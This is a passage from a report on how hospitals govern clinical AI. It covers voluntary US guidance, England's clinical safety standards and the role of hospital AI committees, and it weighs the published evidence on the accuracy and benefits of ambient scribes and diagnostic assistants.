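CHAI's members include companies that sell AI to hospitals, so vendors help shape the standards that hospitals will use to judge them. A group of House Republicans raised a similar concern in 2024, before the guidance came out, when they criticised plans for CHAI-backed laboratories to test AI products because large companies could end up assessing smaller competitors. In autumn 2025 Politico reported that senior officials in the federal health department also did not support the coalition.

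CHAI responds that anyone can join. CHAI (2025) reports nearly 3,000 member organisations, including patient advocacy groups and start-ups, and says that it works by consensus. More than 100 health care organisations helped develop the playbooks. The Joint Commission presents the voluntary approach as an advantage because it lets hospitals "self-govern" while the technology changes quickly.

Open membership is only a partial answer, since a large vendor can send staff to every workshop and a patient group usually can't. Some of the guidance suits vendors. It defends voluntary incident reporting partly as a way to avoid a "stifling regulatory burden", and it recommends only light monitoring of documentation tools, which spares scribe vendors some scrutiny. But it also tells hospitals to demand evidence of testing, reserve audit rights and penalise vendors that break data agreements, which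 an industry writing purely for itself would probably have left out. The certificate does not rate products, so nobody can use it directly to shut out a competitor.

The more serious problem is that no binding rules support the guidance. If a public body set minimum requirements, it would matter much less who wrote the voluntary advice. Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that hospitals want more federal help, with the health department supporting AI governance and helping to evaluate tools.

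### England's safety standards and the letter to boards

England has something the United States lacks, a pair of mandatory safety standards that apply to health software whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 is for the manufacturer and DCB0160 is for the organisation that uses the product. Each requires a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in risk management, and each requires two main documents:

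- A **hazard log** lists what could go wrong, how it could harm a patient, and what controls reduce the risk.
- A **safety case** argues, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

At the invented hospital, one hazard would be that the scribe's draft leaves out an allergy the patient mentioned. The vendor's log might list clinician review as the control. In its own log, the hospital has to assess whether that control works locally, for instance in a clinic where doctors see a patient every ten minutes, or where an interpreter is present. Only the hospital can make this assessment, so copying the vendor's log is not enough.

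Enforcement is weak because nobody routinely inspects these documents. Their quality depends on the safety officer and on whether the hospital is willing to delay a launch. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, can act on inaccurate records or poor governance, but it does not test software.

On July 29, 2026, the day the MHRA said that plain scribes are not devices, its chief executive and a senior NHS England official wrote to hospital leaders. The letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), sets out what boards should assure themselves of:

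- **Accountability.** Users review and approve the output before anyone relies on it for care.
- **Local governance.** The hospital has clinical safety processes and reviews any new function that could turn the product into a device.
- **Training.** Staff know that the output may be inaccurate.
- **Risk management.** The hospital considers privacy, consent and automation bias, has clear incident reporting, and keeps monitoring the risks.
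- **Procurement.** The contract lets the hospital monitor performance, audit the vendor and manage changes, "including at AI model update milestones".

The last item is the most useful, because a vendor can replace the language model without changing anything the clinician sees. A hospital that has already signed a contract without these rights will have to negotiate for them.

The letter does not mention DCB0129 or DCB0160, although its reference to clinical safety processes presumably includes them. It also sets no accuracy threshold or deadline for boards to report back. A board could nominally comply by receiving one presentation. An American hospital can use both the letter and the hazard log as templates, since neither depends on British law.

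### What a hospital AI committee decides

With so little outside inspection, hospitals make most of the decisions themselves. Joint Commission and CHAI say that a hospital does not need a new committee for this. A small hospital can give the job to its existing quality or patient safety committee, as long as someone on it understands the technology.

The guidance suggests that the committee include executives, clinicians, and people who handle compliance, IT, cybersecurity, privacy and incident reporting, along with staff and patients whom the tools affect. The patient safety lead is the most important member to include. In 2026, the Veterans Affairs inspector general criticised the department for introducing chat tools without involving its patient safety centre. If the tool is a scribe, the committee also needs a doctor and a nurse who use it every day, and someone from medical records,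 who will see what happens to the notes later. No one with a financial interest in the vendor should vote.

The committee's main job is to decide whether the hospital uses a tool, for which patients, and with which functions turned on. It should also decide in advance what would make the hospital stop using the tool, and name a person who can switch it off without waiting for the next meeting. Procurement staff can score the competing bids.

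A committee that examines every tool equally closely will soon have a backlog, and staff will work around it. The guidance suggests sorting tools by how close they are to decisions about care and by what could go wrong. The invented hospital might sort its tools like this:

| Tool | What a fault could do | Tier | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat tool for drafting staff rotas, with no patient information | Waste time | Low | A manager, under a standing policy |
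| Scribe that only drafts notes | Put a false fact in the record or leave out a true one | Medium | The committee |
| "Insights", or a chat tool that doctors ask about diagnoses | Lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis | High | The committee, with a report to the board |

Scale can justify moving a tool up a tier. A scribe that drafts 10,000 notes a week has the same kinds of fault as one that drafts 50, but it can harm far more patients before anyone sees a pattern.

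General-purpose chat tools are hard to oversee because nobody submits them for approval. If the committee reviews only purchases, it will never discuss the chatbots staff already have on their phones. The committee should tell staff which tool they may use with patient information, because a ban with no approved alternative will probably just make chatbot use harder to detect.

The committee's record should have one entry for each function, not for each product. Otherwise "insights" could go live under the approval that the hospital gave to the scribe. Each entry should hold:

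- the vendor's stated intended purpose and its written reasons for the product's legal status, with dates
- the product version, the underlying model if the vendor will name it, and which settings are on
- the evidence the committee saw and what was missing from it
- any conditions on use, the person responsible, and the date of the next review

An entry for "insights" might record that the feature is off in every department because the vendor has shown no results from similar hospitals, and that only the chief medical information officer may turn it on. If an update then switches it on by default, the hospital can check the change against a written decision.

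### How many hospitals check their own AI

Two analyses of the American Hospital Association's survey give national figures, though for predictive rather than generative AI. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,425 hospitals that answered in 2023. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias. ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) reports that in 2024, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Neither analysis shows how thorough the evaluations were.

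Nong and colleagues found that local evaluation was more common at hospitals with high operating margins, members of larger health systems and hospitals that built their own models. A hospital that can't afford data scientists is more likely to buy a finished product, and so to rely on a test that the vendor ran on patients elsewhere.

The figures for scribes are probably lower. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with the patients who later developed sepsis, using data it already holds. To check a scribe's note, the hospital needs someone to compare it with the recording before the vendor deletes the audio.

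## Judging the evidence on ambient scribes

A hospital that can't check many notes itself has to rely on published studies. These give fairly clear evidence that scribes save clinicians a little time, and scribes probably make the work less exhausting too. Nobody has a good estimate of how often the notes are wrong, because published error rates depend heavily on how the researchers counted errors.

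### Whether scribes help clinicians

Two randomised trials appeared in NEJM AI at the end of 2025. The larger one, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at UCLA to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use its rival Nabla, or work as usual for two months. Time spent writing each note fell 9.5% more with Nabla than in the control group, with a plausible range of 1.8% to 17.2%, while DAX made no clear difference.

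The time saved per note looks small. Users of Nabla, one of the two scribes tested, cut their time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The control group also became 18 seconds faster without a scribe. But physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the saving on notes that a scribe drafted may be larger than the average. Burnout scores improved by about 7% with either scribe compared with the control group. However, the doctors knew whether they had a scribe, and some may have given better ratings because they got a tool they wanted.

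The Wisconsin trial of Abridge followed 66 clinicians for 24 weeks. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool, each at a randomly assigned time. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Clinicians also spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes. Their work outside working hours fell by half an hour a day, but that result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of daily observations.

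A much larger study in JAMA was not randomised. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians at five academic health systems who received a scribe with 6,772 colleagues who did not. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, the scribe group's documentation time fell by 16 minutes, or about 10%, relative to the comparison group. Total time in the record system fell by only 13 minutes, perhaps because clinicians spent some of the saved time checking documentation or answering messages. The scribe group also saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

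At four of the five systems, clinicians chose whether to have the scribe, so those who had it may have differed from those who did not in ways the analysis could not correct. Only 32% of those who opted in used it in at least half of their visits, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, said the time savings were too modest to fully explain the lower burnout that other studies report. Doctors may value being able to look at the patient instead of the keyboard more than the time saved.

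All three studies took place in outpatient clinics. A fourth, Patient Safety Learning's *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (September 2026), followed staff in several professions at more than one hospital site. It reports that the scribe reduced the documentation burden. Its setting is closer to the invented hospital's wards, but its design is weaker. It compared the same service before and after staff began using the scribe, so other changes during that time could have contributed to the reduction.

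The benefit also depends on what the ambient scribe replaces. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* includes a pilot that compared Abridge with human scribes in one emergency department. For adult patients, physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section with Abridge and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. A hospital that already employs human scribes could therefore lose time by switching.

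The claim that scribes reduce documentation work is credible, but the evidence for it is not strong. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies that found a moderate reduction in workload, but the studies differed greatly and their methods were generally poor.

### What these studies measured about safety

None of the four studies set out mainly to learn whether the notes were right. The table lists the outcomes that come closest.

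| Study | Accuracy of notes | Harm to patients |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA trial | Physicians' answers to a survey | Reported adverse events |
| Wisconsin trial | Scores on a note-quality scale; checks of billing codes | Not a stated outcome |
| JAMA study | Not measured | Not measured |
| Hospital study, September 2026 | Note quality | Not a stated outcome |

In the UCLA trial, physicians said that both products made clinically significant mistakes "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns. Physicians used a scribe in about 15,000 visits during the trial, and the researchers recorded one mild adverse event. That is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers could count an event only if someone noticed it and connected it to the note. If a draft left out an allergy, the harm might come a year later in a different clinic.

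Surveys of users are a poor substitute for checking notes against recordings. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, describe a pilot in Hawaii that assessed safety by asking clinicians to rate 494 of their own notes. The clinicians rated 87% of the notes favourably for accuracy and 83% for thoroughness. But a clinician who has forgotten that the patient mentioned dizziness will not mark a note down for omitting it.

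The same pilot found a large gap between clinicians' impressions and measurements. The share of clinicians who said they spent eight or more hours a week on records outside clinic hours fell from 32% to 8%. But the record system's logs, which the researchers analysed only for frequent users, showed a fall of less than four minutes a day, which was not statistically significant. If clinicians can misjudge their time by that much, their estimate of how many errors they sign also deserves some caution.

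This gap appears throughout the research. The review *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* found six studies of scribes in real use and reported that they rarely addressed transcription errors or invented content.

### An audit of three commercial scribes

In an August 2026 audit, Fox and colleagues checked notes against transcripts. They put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes: 57 recorded UK primary care consultations with actors as patients, 45 simulated US outpatient visits, and 40 scenarios that the team wrote. One scribe produced two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes.

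AI models did most of the checking:

1. One model searched every note twelve times. Eleven searches each looked for a known type of failure, and the twelfth looked for anything else. This produced 13,678 possible errors.
2. The same model discarded those it considered unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Two models from different companies tried to refute each remaining candidate. If they disagreed, a third model decided.
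4. The 618 candidates that survived counted as verified failures.

Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, with a plausible range of 27.0% to 35.6%) had at least one verified failure. The total of 618 overstates the number of separate mistakes because two searches could find the same one. The team estimates about 265 distinct errors. The share of notes is the safer figure because each note counts once, however many times the searches flagged it.

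The six largest groups of failures were:

| Kind of failure | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines missing or wrong | 111 | The doctor advised up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note halved the dose |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Diagnosis left out | 53 | The doctor told the patient it looked like gastroenteritis, and the note gave only the advice |
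| Invented dates | 44 | "Yesterday" became a specific calendar date |
| History written up as an examination | 42 | A telephone consultation produced physical examination findings |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | An ECG that staff still had to arrange appeared as performed |

Some of these errors could harm patients. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. By contrast, the missing diagnoses all came from one product, which suggests a fault in its note format that the vendor could probably fix.

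If the 31.3% rate applied to the invented hospital, about 3,100 of its scribe's weekly drafts would contain at least one failure. That is far more than the 100 seriously faulty notes assumed so far, although clinicians would correct some of the drafts before signing and not every failure is serious.

### How the review standard changes the count

A *review standard* is the rule a reviewer uses to decide whether something in a note counts as an error. Fox and colleagues measured how much their review standard affected the result. They took 115 of the notes, containing 1,295 candidate errors, and had the same AI model judge the same evidence under two different instructions.

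The strict instruction was to refute a candidate if refuting it was at all defensible, and to reject it when uncertain. With this instruction, the model confirmed 121 candidates, or 9.3%. The lenient instruction was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. With that instruction, the model confirmed 1,023, or 79.0%.

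The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. At the invented hospital, the number of faulty drafts would rise from about 2,800 a week to about 9,700, with no change to the software. A vendor and a critic could therefore report very different but honest figures for the same scribe.

For example, the strict panel of models confirmed 4.3% of the candidates for text in the wrong section of the note, while the lenient reviewer confirmed 88.5%. A reviewer can defend almost any misplaced sentence because the information is in the note, but most reviewers would still want to move it.

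The share of notes flagged also depended on which model reviewed them. Under the same strict instruction, the second company's model flagged 54.8% of the notes, about twice as many as the first company's model.

The strict count is useful for finding errors that are hard to dispute, and the lenient count is closer to how much a careful clinician might want to correct, so neither is the one correct standard. There is some evidence that clinicians lean towards the lenient side. Two clinicians, one of them an author of the study, reviewed 46 items without knowing which ones the panel had rejected. The items included 13 that the panel had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians considered all 13 to be real errors. But they accepted 45 of the 46 items, so they may have tended to agree with anything flagged. The 31.3% figure is probably nearer to a minimum than to a midpoint, but 13 items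 are too few to be sure.

More human reviewers would not necessarily settle which documentation errors are genuine. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine. The clinicians' agreement was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Omissions are also hard to judge because reviewers have to decide where in the note a fact should appear. The strict panel accepted a fact stated anywhere in the note. In a sample of 40 alleged omissions that it rejected, it rejected 10 because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Under this rule, a penicillin allergy mentioned in the history would count as recorded even if the allergy list was blank. A doctor who checks only the list before prescribing would miss it.

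### Limits of the audit

The scribes had no access to patient records. A scribe connected to a hospital's record system would normally have the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit, so it would be less likely to invent them. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a failure from 31.3% to 24.8%. An integrated scribe's failure rate could still differ from 24.8%, because access to the chart can also introduce errors that the audit could not detect.

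None of the consultations was live. They were all in English and covered primary care and outpatient visits, so the results are weak evidence about a ward round with four people talking. The overall rate depends on the mix of recordings, because the rate ranged from 43.4% of notes for the UK consultations to 13.5% for one set of scenarios that the team wrote.

The authors work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI and benefits if hospitals believe that scribe errors are common and hard to count. In the study's favour, it did not use Composo's commercial products, and the authors published their instructions, results and code so that others can repeat the method. But they did not name the three scribes or release the notes, so nobody can check the figures for each product. Clinicians formally checked only 33 of the 618 verified failures, and upheld 32.

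These limits affect the headline rate much more than they affect the experiment on review standards. That experiment compared two instructions on the same material, so the choice of consultations and the missing records can't explain the large difference in results.

### Why rates per sentence and per note don't compare

Asgari and colleagues published a seemingly far better result in 2025. Fifty doctors examined 12,999 sentences in notes written by a language model and found that 1.47% contained hallucinations and that the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Fox and colleagues, who cite these figures, describe the work as vendor-affiliated.

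The 1.47% rate is per sentence and the 31.3% rate is per note, so they don't show that one scribe was twenty times better. The unit matters here, as it does for the error rate that Pieces advertised to Texas hospitals. If each note has 30 sentences and hallucinations are spread at random, the chance that a note contains none is 0.9853 to the 30th power, or about 64%. About 36% of notes would therefore contain at least one.

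That conversion depends on note length and on whether hallucinations cluster, neither of which a rate per sentence shows. With 10 sentences per note, only about 14% of notes would contain a hallucination. If hallucinations always came in groups of three, about 15% of 30-sentence notes would be affected.

The omission rate uses yet another denominator, the number of sentences in the conversation. If a consultation contained 200 sentences, a rate of 3.45% would mean about seven were omitted. Some of those might be important and others might not matter.

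Biro and colleagues report a third kind of figure, the share of errors that fall into each type. Residents read scripted consultations aloud to two commercial scribes, and reviewers sorted the 127 resulting errors. Omissions made up 83% of one scribe's errors and 54% of the other's. These percentages don't measure how often each scribe made mistakes, since omissions would make up 100% of the errors for a scribe that made only two errors, both omissions.

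Omissions were only 23.1% of verified failures in Fox and colleagues' audit, but this does not show that newer scribes leave less out. The strict panel confirmed 6.1% of the candidates from the search for omissions and 24.6% of those from the search for fabrications, since it is easier to prove that a sentence is false than that a missing one was necessary. Fox and colleagues also found that 15.4% of notes had an omission, close to the 18% in an earlier pilot where physicians reviewed 356 of their own drafts. The match may be partly luck because the methods were very different, but both figures measure the share of notes with an omission.

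### Scores for note quality

Other studies rate the whole note instead of counting its errors. Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes on a modified Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) without knowing who had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

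The largest gap was in a case of acute back pain, where human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and AI notes 20.3. Federal Practitioner reports that the gaps were also wider when the recording had background noise or the speaker wore a mask, both of which are common in hospitals. The researchers' contracts prevented them from interpreting the results for individual vendors, so hospitals can't use the study to choose which scribe to buy.

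The comparison probably favors the humans somewhat. They wrote from a recording as part of a study, rather than after writing many other notes that day. The AI notes were also unedited drafts, whereas a hospital would have a clinician correct them.

A more basic problem is that scores on the scale can be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two raters scored each of 220 emergency department notes on the original PDQI-9. The correlation between their scores was 0.07, so one rater's score was almost no help in predicting the other's. Averaging several raters' scores helps, and random disagreement is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points that favours humans. But a hospital should not choose one scribe over another because it scored two points higher.

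Even a reliable quality score can miss a dangerous error, because a note can be organised, concise and useful and still contain the wrong dose. The Wisconsin trial used a related scale, the PDSQI-9, and average scores ranged from 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5 across its measures. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, tested six products on four simulated visits. They rated the notes from all six as good to excellent, but found that none of the products was consistently free of errors.

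### Evaluations by vendors

Vendors have the recordings, notes and money to run large evaluations, but they also decide what counts as an error in their own product.

Palm, Manikantan and colleagues worked at Suki AI, which sells an ambient scribe, when they evaluated one in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*. They reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same visits. The closeness of the 31% to Fox and colleagues' 31.3% means very little, because Palm and colleagues asked reviewers a single yes-or-no question about hallucinations, while Fox and colleagues also counted omissions, misplaced text and other failures.

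Two other vendor studies, both described by Fox and colleagues, show again how much the definition matters. In one, Vachhani and colleagues changed the rules so that a clinically reasonable inference counted as supported by the conversation. The share of notes with a hallucination fell from 35.2% to 9.1%, although the notes were the same. The change is defensible in some cases. If a patient describes taking insulin for years, few doctors would object to a note that mentions diabetes. But the change makes the scribe's own guesses harder to count as errors, and whether a scribe guesses at diagnoses is one of the things a hospital most needs to know.

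In the other, Bergman and colleagues reported errors in 24.4% of AI notes when an automated reviewer checked them and in 6.2% when clinicians checked them without help. Either the automated reviewer flagged many things that were not errors, or the clinicians missed most of the errors. The second possibility is a problem for anyone who treats human review as the gold standard. The vendor deserves credit for publishing both figures, since the lower one alone would have made its product look better.

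The definition of an omission is sometimes hard to find. One vendor advertised that its notes captured 90.2% of the relevant information, but it counted an omission only if it was major or critical. A scribe could therefore leave out any number of smaller facts without lowering its score.

Vendor evaluations have some value, and a vendor that reports its own product doing worse than physicians is being open about unfavorable results. A hospital should treat these evaluations as evidence of how the product performs under rules the vendor chose, and should ask to see those rules.

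### Errors in notes written without AI

A scribe that makes mistakes can still be an improvement, because doctors forget things, copy old text forward and write notes hours after the visit. The useful comparison is between the notes clinicians sign with a scribe and those they sign without one, and there is very little evidence on it.

Palm and colleagues' 20% is one of the few figures for physician-written notes that were checked in the same way as AI notes. It came from a single question in a vendor's study, so it is not a general error rate for doctors. Together with Reddy and colleagues' results, it suggests that unedited AI drafts are worse than clinicians' notes. Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes for comparison, so their audit cannot show whether the scribes made records better or worse.

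Research on real consultations has found mixed results. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observers timed doctors before and after they started using a scribe. Documentation took 42.7 fewer seconds per consultation with the scribe. The notes became longer and recorded more examination signs and plans, but fewer symptoms. The extra detail may help the next doctor, but the missing symptoms may make the notes less useful, and note length doesn't show which effect is larger.

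Clinicians' edits to the draft could change the comparison completely. Taylor Anderson, who led a 2025 study of five scribe platforms, told Federal Practitioner that no current research examined the edited note that would go into the chart. Anderson's study also examined drafts, and found an average of three errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm. The signed notes could be better than before if clinicians fix nearly all such errors, but if they fix only half, the hospital may have replaced its doctors' familiar mistakes with less familiar ones.

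### Questions to ask about a published error rate

A hospital can put these questions to a vendor, or to the authors of any study that a vendor cites:

- What exact instruction did the reviewers follow? Ask for the wording, and for the result under a stricter or looser version if anyone has tried one.
- Is the figure a share of sentences, notes or errors? If it is per sentence, ask how many notes had at least one error.
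- Which kinds of error did the reviewers look for? Fox and colleagues did not search for stigmatising language, for example, so their results do not show that it is rare.
- Did the reviewers compare the note with the recording, with a transcript or with the clinician's memory? A transcript made by the scribe itself will share its hearing mistakes.
- Did they check the draft or the signed note?
- Were the consultations real, and did they resemble the hospital's own? The invented hospital would want results from wards, emergency patients and visits with an interpreter, using a scribe that had access to the chart.
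- How did notes written without AI do under the same review?
- How many notes did they check? With 115 notes, Fox and colleagues' plausible range ran from 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to separate two products whose true rates were ten points apart.
- Which version of the product did they test, and when? None of the three scribes in that audit gave the researchers a version number, so a hospital may not be able to tell whether a result applies to the software it is buying.
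- Who paid for the study, and can someone else repeat it? The AI fees for checking all 565 notes came to about $530, so cost alone is a poor excuse for a vendor that has never run such a test.

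## Judging the evidence on diagnostic assistants and chat tools

Language models now answer medical exam questions almost perfectly and outscore many doctors on written cases. In the best live-care trial so far, a diagnostic assistant improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans but made no clear difference to patients' recovery. None of this research tested "insights" on the invented hospital's patients, and much of it used models that their makers have since replaced.

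Much of the later work followed the pattern of a small trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 doctors to work through complex written cases with their usual resources, and randomly gave some of them GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion*. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The plausible effect of having GPT-4 ranged from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so the trial ruled out a large benefit but not a modest one.

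Researchers have since repeated this comparison in several settings, testing a model alone, a clinician alone and a clinician with a model. The table lists the evidence from furthest from patient care to closest.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Whether the model has medical knowledge | Whether its advice is complete and safe |
| Written cases | How often the advice is wrong or incomplete | What a clinician would do with the advice |
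| Trials of clinicians on written cases | Whether the tool changes clinicians' answers | Whether it helps when clinicians must gather the facts themselves |
| Studies in live care | Whether clinicians use the tool, and how it affects their decisions | Whether patients do better, unless the study follows them |
| Trials that follow patients | Whether patients do better | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

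### Exam questions

MedQA is a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. TechTarget reports that a new OpenEvidence model answered all 660 correctly, while Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%. The highest and lowest of these scores differ by about six questions.

A hospital can't use a test to choose between products if they all score above 99% on it. Unlike most patients' cases, exam questions also supply the relevant facts and have one right answer.

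### Written cases and harmful advice

Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a harder test in *First, do NOHARM* and revised it in mid-2026. They began with real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, changed details that could identify patients, and kept 100 cases in ten specialties. Specialists and other doctors then rated 4,249 possible actions on a scale from 1 (taking the action could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An error counted as severe only if all three raters of that action agreed.

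The researchers tested 20 recent general models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system did better than that, but this is a weak test because few doctors would respond to these questions by doing nothing.

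In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded that it was reasonable to proceed with the next infusion, with precautions. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling it and referring her urgently to an allergist.

If the invented hospital's doctors asked "insights" 1,000 questions like these every week, the published range implies that 29 to 246 of the answers would contain a potentially severe error. Actual harm should be much rarer. The automated grader was strict and often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and a doctor might take that action anyway. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the scores as rates of real clinical events. The cases were also outpatient puzzles, so they are weak evidence about emergencies and wards.

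The benchmark includes ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice, such as an added past illness. Every model performed worse on these variants. This matters for a tool that reads hospital charts, which contain many old and irrelevant problems.

In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used cases closer to hospital work, drawn from 546 emergency admissions. Language-model agents diagnosed between 86.1% and 91.7% of them correctly. The researchers' own system reached 86.5% and was much faster. In the four cases where it was confident but wrong, they traced each decision to a single imaging report. The admissions covered only 12 diseases, so these figures probably overstate how well the systems would do on everyone who arrives at an emergency department.

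### Clinicians using a model on written cases

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in April 2026 with 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote management plans for six of the cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. This result was better than Goh and colleagues', and the trial was larger and used a much newer model, but the cases and scoring also differed. The physicians with AI still scored lower than the leading models alone.

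How much a model helps also depends on who is using it. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Those with a model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with a model and none of those without one gave the correct diagnosis. A hospital shouldn't expect gains that large from experienced rheumatologists, though a surgeon with a question about rheumatology may benefit more like the students did.

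### Why a doctor with a model can score below the model alone

Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors might have written poor prompts, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that their trial tested none of these explanations.

Wu and colleagues' chat logs are better evidence. Some physicians never used the assistant they had. Those who did sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left out appropriate actions that the assistant had proposed. Adding all of its recommendations to their own plans would have produced higher scores than either they or the assistant achieved, so the physicians were contributing something the assistant lacked.

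What a doctor writes can also make a model's answers worse. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 models on questions that included a clinician's mistaken reasoning. The models' diagnoses became less accurate, and the models copied harmful next steps that the clinician had proposed. They copied fewer of these steps when each model answered the same question several times and only the steps that appeared in most of its answers were kept. In 10 of the 21 models, this filter would have removed every copied step that could have been fatal. A doctor who writes "I think this is a migraine, what should I prescribe?" will probably get a less independent opinion than one who lists the findings and asks what could explain them.

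The comparison is somewhat unfair to doctors, though, because the "model alone" relies on a clinician's work. Before the model receives a written case, somebody has questioned and examined the patient and decided which findings to include. In a real consultation, "insights" has only what the patient and doctor say and what is in the chart. If nobody asks about jaw pain, the model may not suggest an inflamed artery.

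The scoring also affects the results, because a rubric that rewards every appropriate action favours long, complete answers, and a physician may leave out counselling or follow-up that they see as someone else's job. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, although their instructions asked for complete plans. While these trials are weak evidence for removing the doctor, they give good reason to doubt a vendor who presents the model's score as the result a hospital's doctors will get.

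### Early studies in live care

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, automatically sends what the clinician types into the patient's record to an OpenAI model and alerts the clinician to possible mistakes. In a 2025 study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to OpenAI, Penda's partner in the study.

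Those are relative reductions, so a 16% reduction could mean a fall from 50 errors per 100 visits to 42, or from 5 to 4.2. The figures count clinicians' errors, which do not always harm patients.

Penda had put a lot of work into the tool before the study. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an earlier version that needed changes so that it would alert clinicians at the right moments without wearing them out. A hospital that turns on a similar feature without that preparation may get a smaller benefit.

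Google tested AMIE, its experimental medical chatbot, at a primary care clinic in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 98 patients described their symptoms to the chatbot before an appointment, and their doctors received the transcripts. The chatbot's suggested diagnoses matched the eventual one in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*.

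Physicians monitored live as Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients. No chat met the study's criteria for a safety stop, though with only 98 chats the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The physicians stepped in to correct or supplement up to six chats. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes that the study had no comparison group, took place at one hospital and had funding from Google's parent company. Patients used the chatbot themselves, so the study is only indirect evidence about a tool for doctors.

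### A trial that followed patients

In June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial of AI Consult by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first anywhere to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool. They randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who learned something from the tool could apply it to later patients seen without it.

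The main outcome was whether experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days. This occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results differ in direction, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the comparison group.

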